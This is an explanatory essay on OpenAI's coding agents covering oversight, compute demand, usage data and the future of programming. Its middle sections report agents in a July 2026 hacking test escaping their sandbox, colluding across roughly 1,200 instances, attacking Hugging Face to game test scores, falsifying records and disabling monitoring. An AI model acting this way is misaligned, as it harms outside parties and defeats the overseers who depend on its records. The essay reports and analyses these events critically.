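Code review also doesn't show how the agent behaved while it was working. The shop's agent could copy the customer database somewhere it shouldn't be and then submit a flawless pull request. For this reason, Trębacz presented review as one of several layers. Other layers monitor the model's reasoning before it acts, or check and restrict its actions as it takes them.

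In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, agents escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This was not a customer's Codex job, and OpenAI said in its technical report that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had not intended to release. But the test relied on the same basic protection as Codex, a sandbox.

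METR, the organization behind the time-horizon estimates, sent two staff members to investigate, along with a contractor from the research group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

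The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, while Hugging Face thought they were after the answers to the test. Either way, they joined in an attack on an outside company to do better on the test, despite recognizing that this was outside their assigned tasks. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained records that agents had successfully falsified, all on a small scale. That is worrying for any oversight that depends on reading such records.

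OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It is hard for people to control agents without knowing what the agents are doing. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July, and let the company redact non-public information, though they said they had disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. Because there were more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, they also left much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

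### The lawsuit and Brockman's defense

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing.

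OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Other labs' problems don't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own. That charge is still an allegation, but Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosures. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, which is the problem scalable oversight is supposed to prevent.

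Brockman defended OpenAI's security in the Stratechery interview. He said that the July test did have a sandbox and that the AI had found "very creative" ways out. He also said that OpenAI had expected powerful hacking models and, early in 2026, had assigned some of its best engineers to build a sandbox from first principles. He didn't say whether the agents in the July test were running in that new sandbox.

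The interviewer asked why OpenAI had talked about the danger in February without using its models to test its own sandbox. Brockman answered that an earlier effort would have used much less capable models and made much less progress. This is his weakest argument, because models that could break out of the sandbox in July could have helped OpenAI look for the holes beforehand.

Brockman was more convincing about what had changed since then. He said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and used its new model Astra to find vulnerabilities and help fix them. He also said that safety, security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) were almost becoming the bottleneck to development. When the interviewer suggested that giving better models fewer rules would eventually make them uncontrollable, Brockman said OpenAI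 had "line of sight" to being able to monitor them, which is a weaker claim than saying it already could.

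## The forecast: many agents, scarce compute and a changed programming job

Agents become harder to control as their number grows, and Sottiaux expected many of them. He said in the episode that OpenAI had "strong conviction" that people, teams and organizations would supervise and steer "large populations of agents somewhere in the cloud" to produce economic value. According to Business Insider, he expected "millions of agents working in our and companies' data centers" in "a couple of years". If that means two years, the forecast runs until September 2027.

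Parts of this forecast could come true without the rest. There could be millions of agents that don't work together, or that work together without people in charge, or that cost more than they produce. Only the number of agents is specific, and Sottiaux didn't say whether it includes every agent that runs, even for ten minutes, or only those running at the same moment.

He was vaguer about coordination. He wanted a "multi-agent" system that individuals and organizations could steer, aligned with "the whole intent of organizations", but admitted that this was "a bit nebulous". Organizations often don't have a single intent. The online shop's finance department may want to refuse more refunds while customer service wants to grant them, and somebody would have to settle the disagreement for the agents working for both.

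### Why more agents need more compute

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models. A person chatting with a model needs it only while the model is answering, so demand depends on how many people are chatting and for how long. Agents keep working when nobody is at the keyboard, which changes the calculation:

compute needed = people × agents per person × running time × compute per agent-hour

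Suppose ten people at the shop each get six minutes of answers a day from a chatbot, so the model runs for one hour in total. If each of them instead has five agents working for eight hours, the total is 400 hours. Compute might not rise 400-fold, because agents spend some time waiting for tests to finish. But an agent's prompts are also much longer than those in a typical chat.

Brockman extended this reasoning in a later CNBC interview, saying the world would need "10 billion GPUs", the chips that run AI models, so that everyone could have one working for them even while they slept. TechRadar objected that this would require "petawatt electricity". That figure is about 100 times too high if each chip draws one kilowatt, since 10 billion chips would then need 10 terawatts, which is still an enormous amount. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to building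 30 gigawatts of capacity. At one kilowatt per chip, that would power 30 million chips, or one for about every 270 people.

Brockman leads that construction program, so he has a large stake in the demand materializing. In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), an April interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he described OpenAI's business as acquiring compute and reselling it "at a margin". He called the demand for intelligence "unlimited" and said OpenAI definitely didn't have enough compute. He had answered "All of it" when his team asked how much to buy for the launch of ChatGPT.

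The compute shortage has forced OpenAI to choose between projects. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company couldn't fully supply even its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, and he said it was hard to sustain two separate lines of models with limited compute.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the chips in existence at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model similar to Kimi K2.6. The range is wide because chips work more slowly when requests are long. If each agent generates 50 tokens per second, those chips could run between 10 million and 400 million agents at once. The lower figure is probably more realistic because agents have long histories, which make their requests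 long. The same chips also have to train models and serve chatbots. On this estimate, Sottiaux's millions of agents look feasible, but Brockman's agent for every person does not, at least with those chips.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year before November 2026, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so chip counts alone understate how many agents the world can run. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, has started measuring "Agents per Megawatt" instead. It replays real coding jobs on a system to find how many agents the system can serve at an acceptable speed.

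In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. That is more than Epoch AI's figure for a whole year, and it doesn't include any increase in agents per person or hours per agent. This growth supports Brockman's claim of a compute shortage, although Codex started from a small base and can't keep growing this fast for long.

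### How many agents people run

The study by Johnston and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on how people use Codex, but OpenAI's own employees and paid contractors conducted it, using data that outsiders can't check.

Even at OpenAI, agents were not yet the normal way to work when the episode came out. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), ChatGPT remained the company's default AI tool for the first few months after Codex's release. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens that OpenAI's staff generated with the two products. Lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex in January but switched to it within a few months.

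Outside the company, the change was much less complete. Among people who had used either product in the previous 28 days, 17.3% of those with an organization's account had used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those with a personal account. But these are small shares of a very large number of people. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported more than five million weekly Codex users in early June. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), an interview from July, Brockman put the number of people using agents at 10 or 20 million, compared with a billion for ChatGPT.

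With five million people using Codex each week, millions of agents were probably already starting work every week. Far fewer were running at any moment. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. If all five million users had matched that every day, an average of about 520,000 agents would have been running at once. The real number was probably lower because most people outside OpenAI use Codex far less, though a few heavy users raise the average. Other companies' agents would add to the total. About 40% of requests to Codex used no tools, so some of the Codex "agents" were only answering questions.

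In the week before 11 June, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had more than one agent running at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7% kept to one, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point. In July, Johnston said in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) that around 10% of users at OpenAI peaked at more than ten agents at once.

A person can run ten agents at once without having them work together. Johnston described starting one to analyze data, another to tidy some code and a third to check a paper for typos. None of them needed the others, and Johnston was the only connection between them. Codex can also divide one job among subagents, which is closer to what Sottiaux had in mind. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in worked together with no person steering them, so agents can evidently coordinate before people know how to direct that coordination.

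### What the work is worth

Sottiaux's promise of economic value is the hardest part of the forecast to test, because OpenAI mostly reports how much people ask of Codex and how much text it produces. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. Generating 13 times as many tokens doesn't mean doing 13 times as much legal work, and somebody may also have to read the extra text.

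The size of the jobs is more informative. Johnston and colleagues had a model read a sample of requests from personal accounts and estimate how long each job would take an experienced person. The share of users who sent at least one request for a job of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For jobs of at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

People clearly gave Codex more ambitious jobs, and they might not have kept doing so if the results had been useless. But the model estimated the length of each job from the request and didn't check whether Codex finished it. A request for a complete accounting system counts the same whether the resulting system is good or broken. METR's time horizons, by contrast, depend on how often the agent succeeds. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an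 hour's work. Johnston and colleagues interpret the later, smaller requests as refinements, but some may have been attempts to fix what Codex got wrong.

The Next Web fairly pointed out that no independent party had verified OpenAI's usage figures. It was wrong to complain that the study ignores whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use Codex, since Johnston and colleagues mention training sessions, strong support from the organization and unlimited use. They agree that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace, but think it may show what other workplaces will look like once the obstacles to adoption are gone.

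Other companies may not follow, or may take a long time. OpenAI reported that the 10% of its business customers that used AI most generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January 2026, and later 8.3 times as many. Typical firms may have been increasing their use too, but they were falling further behind the leaders.

Johnston and colleagues also review studies that measured more than usage. In a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, workers who received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they did more tasks or different ones. That tool was much less capable than a 2026 agent and the workers weren't writing software, so the result is weak evidence about programmers using Codex. A more relevant 2026 study by Demirer and colleagues found that large gains on single tasks may only partly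 reach the final product, because people further down the line are still a bottleneck. At the shop, for example, a change that took Codex ten minutes may wait until Thursday for the one person who understands invoices.

### Human attention as the bottleneck

Sequoia titled its April interview with Brockman "Why Human Attention Is the New Bottleneck", and OpenAI's own figures show how serious this bottleneck can be. The heaviest 1% of Codex users on its staff each ran at least about 71 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. Someone who spent eight hours solely supervising those agents would have less than seven minutes for each hour of their work, and half that if the number of agents doubled. The supervisor would have to use that time to read the result, decide whether it was right and choose what to do next.

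Limited attention also weakens Brockman's claim that demand is unlimited. The compute calculation multiplies the number of people by the number of agents each person runs, but each person can direct only a limited number. OpenAI's employees can use as much Codex as they like, yet the median employee had it running for only 2.5 hours a day. That was probably because they lacked suitable work, or time to describe and check it, rather than compute. Brockman could answer that use was still growing quickly, and that people will delegate more as the models improve.

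OpenAI is trying to reduce the time people spend giving instructions. Brockman told Sequoia about Chronicle, a tool that lets Codex see what someone is doing on their computer and remember it. "Why are you explaining to your computer what's going on?" he asked. This might save a programmer from describing the delivery rule again, but the programmer would still have to check what the agent did to it.

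Users could also check their agents' work less. In the July interview, Brockman gave the example of an agent that contacts guests about their dietary needs before an event. It might draft the emails and ask for permission to send them, or send them without asking if the user trusts it enough. Brockman said agents have to earn that trust and that the user needs control and oversight. This works well for emails to guests, because an annoyed guest will probably reply. But if the shop's agent starts giving free delivery on orders of exactly $100, no customer is likely to complain. After months without a complaint, the owner could trust the agent more while it is losing the shop money.

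Agents could also supervise other agents, which is one aim of scalable oversight. Human attention would then no longer limit how many agents can run, and the compute calculation would hold again. But people would read the supervising agents' reports instead of looking at the work itself. Sottiaux forecasts that humanity will "supervise and steer" large populations of agents. With millions of them, people will have to do much of that through such reports, so his forecast depends on the reports being accurate.

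### Whether to learn to code

The guests advised learning both programming and how to use AI. Business Insider's report on the episode adds a reason to learn programming. Engineers and computer science professors had told the publication that it's obvious when someone using an agent can't code.

In the spring of 2026, Brockman gave Kantrowitz a more practical reason to learn programming. People without programming experience ran into error messages while setting up Codex that a developer would know how to fix. OpenAI wants to remove those obstacles, so this may soon stop being a good reason. Being able to tell whether the agent's work is right will probably remain useful for longer.

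The programming job is changing quickly. Brockman told Sequoia that during December 2025 coding agents went from writing about 20% of people's code to about 80%. He also described a systems engineer at OpenAI who had got no value from several generations of models. The engineer wrote a design for a complicated optimization, expected to take a team a week, and gave it to the model before going to bed. By morning the model had built it, found that it was slow, measured where the time was going and improved it. Brockman picked this one success, but it is a good example of why programming knowledge can still matter, because the engineer knew what to ask for even though the model wrote the code.

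Users ask Codex to explain existing code, test changes and manage the systems that software runs on, as well as write new code. Johnston and colleagues cite a study of real coding-agent sessions by Baumann and colleagues, who found that users had to correct the agents a lot. Correcting an agent is difficult for someone who can't read the code.

Some people can manage without knowing how to program. OpenAI's economics team received about 500 research proposals in one spreadsheet. The team's chief of staff, who had no programming experience, used Codex to turn the spreadsheet into a website where colleagues could read and rate the proposals. Before Codex, they would have struggled through the spreadsheet. Learning to code first would have been a waste of time for a tool like this, because the team could easily see whether it worked. A mistake in the shop's invoices, however, can stay hidden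 and cost money.

Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 study of job advertisements by Chen and colleagues, who found that employers wanted fewer people, with fewer skills, for jobs that AI could easily automate, but more people, with more complex skills, for jobs in which people work with AI. Programming includes both kinds of work, so this doesn't settle what will happen to programmers overall.

Beginners may have the most to worry about, because many programmers learned to recognize bad code by writing code themselves. Among Codex users with organizational accounts, early-career workers and contractors used it especially heavily for writing code. If beginners hand most of their coding to an agent, they will need to get that practice some other way.
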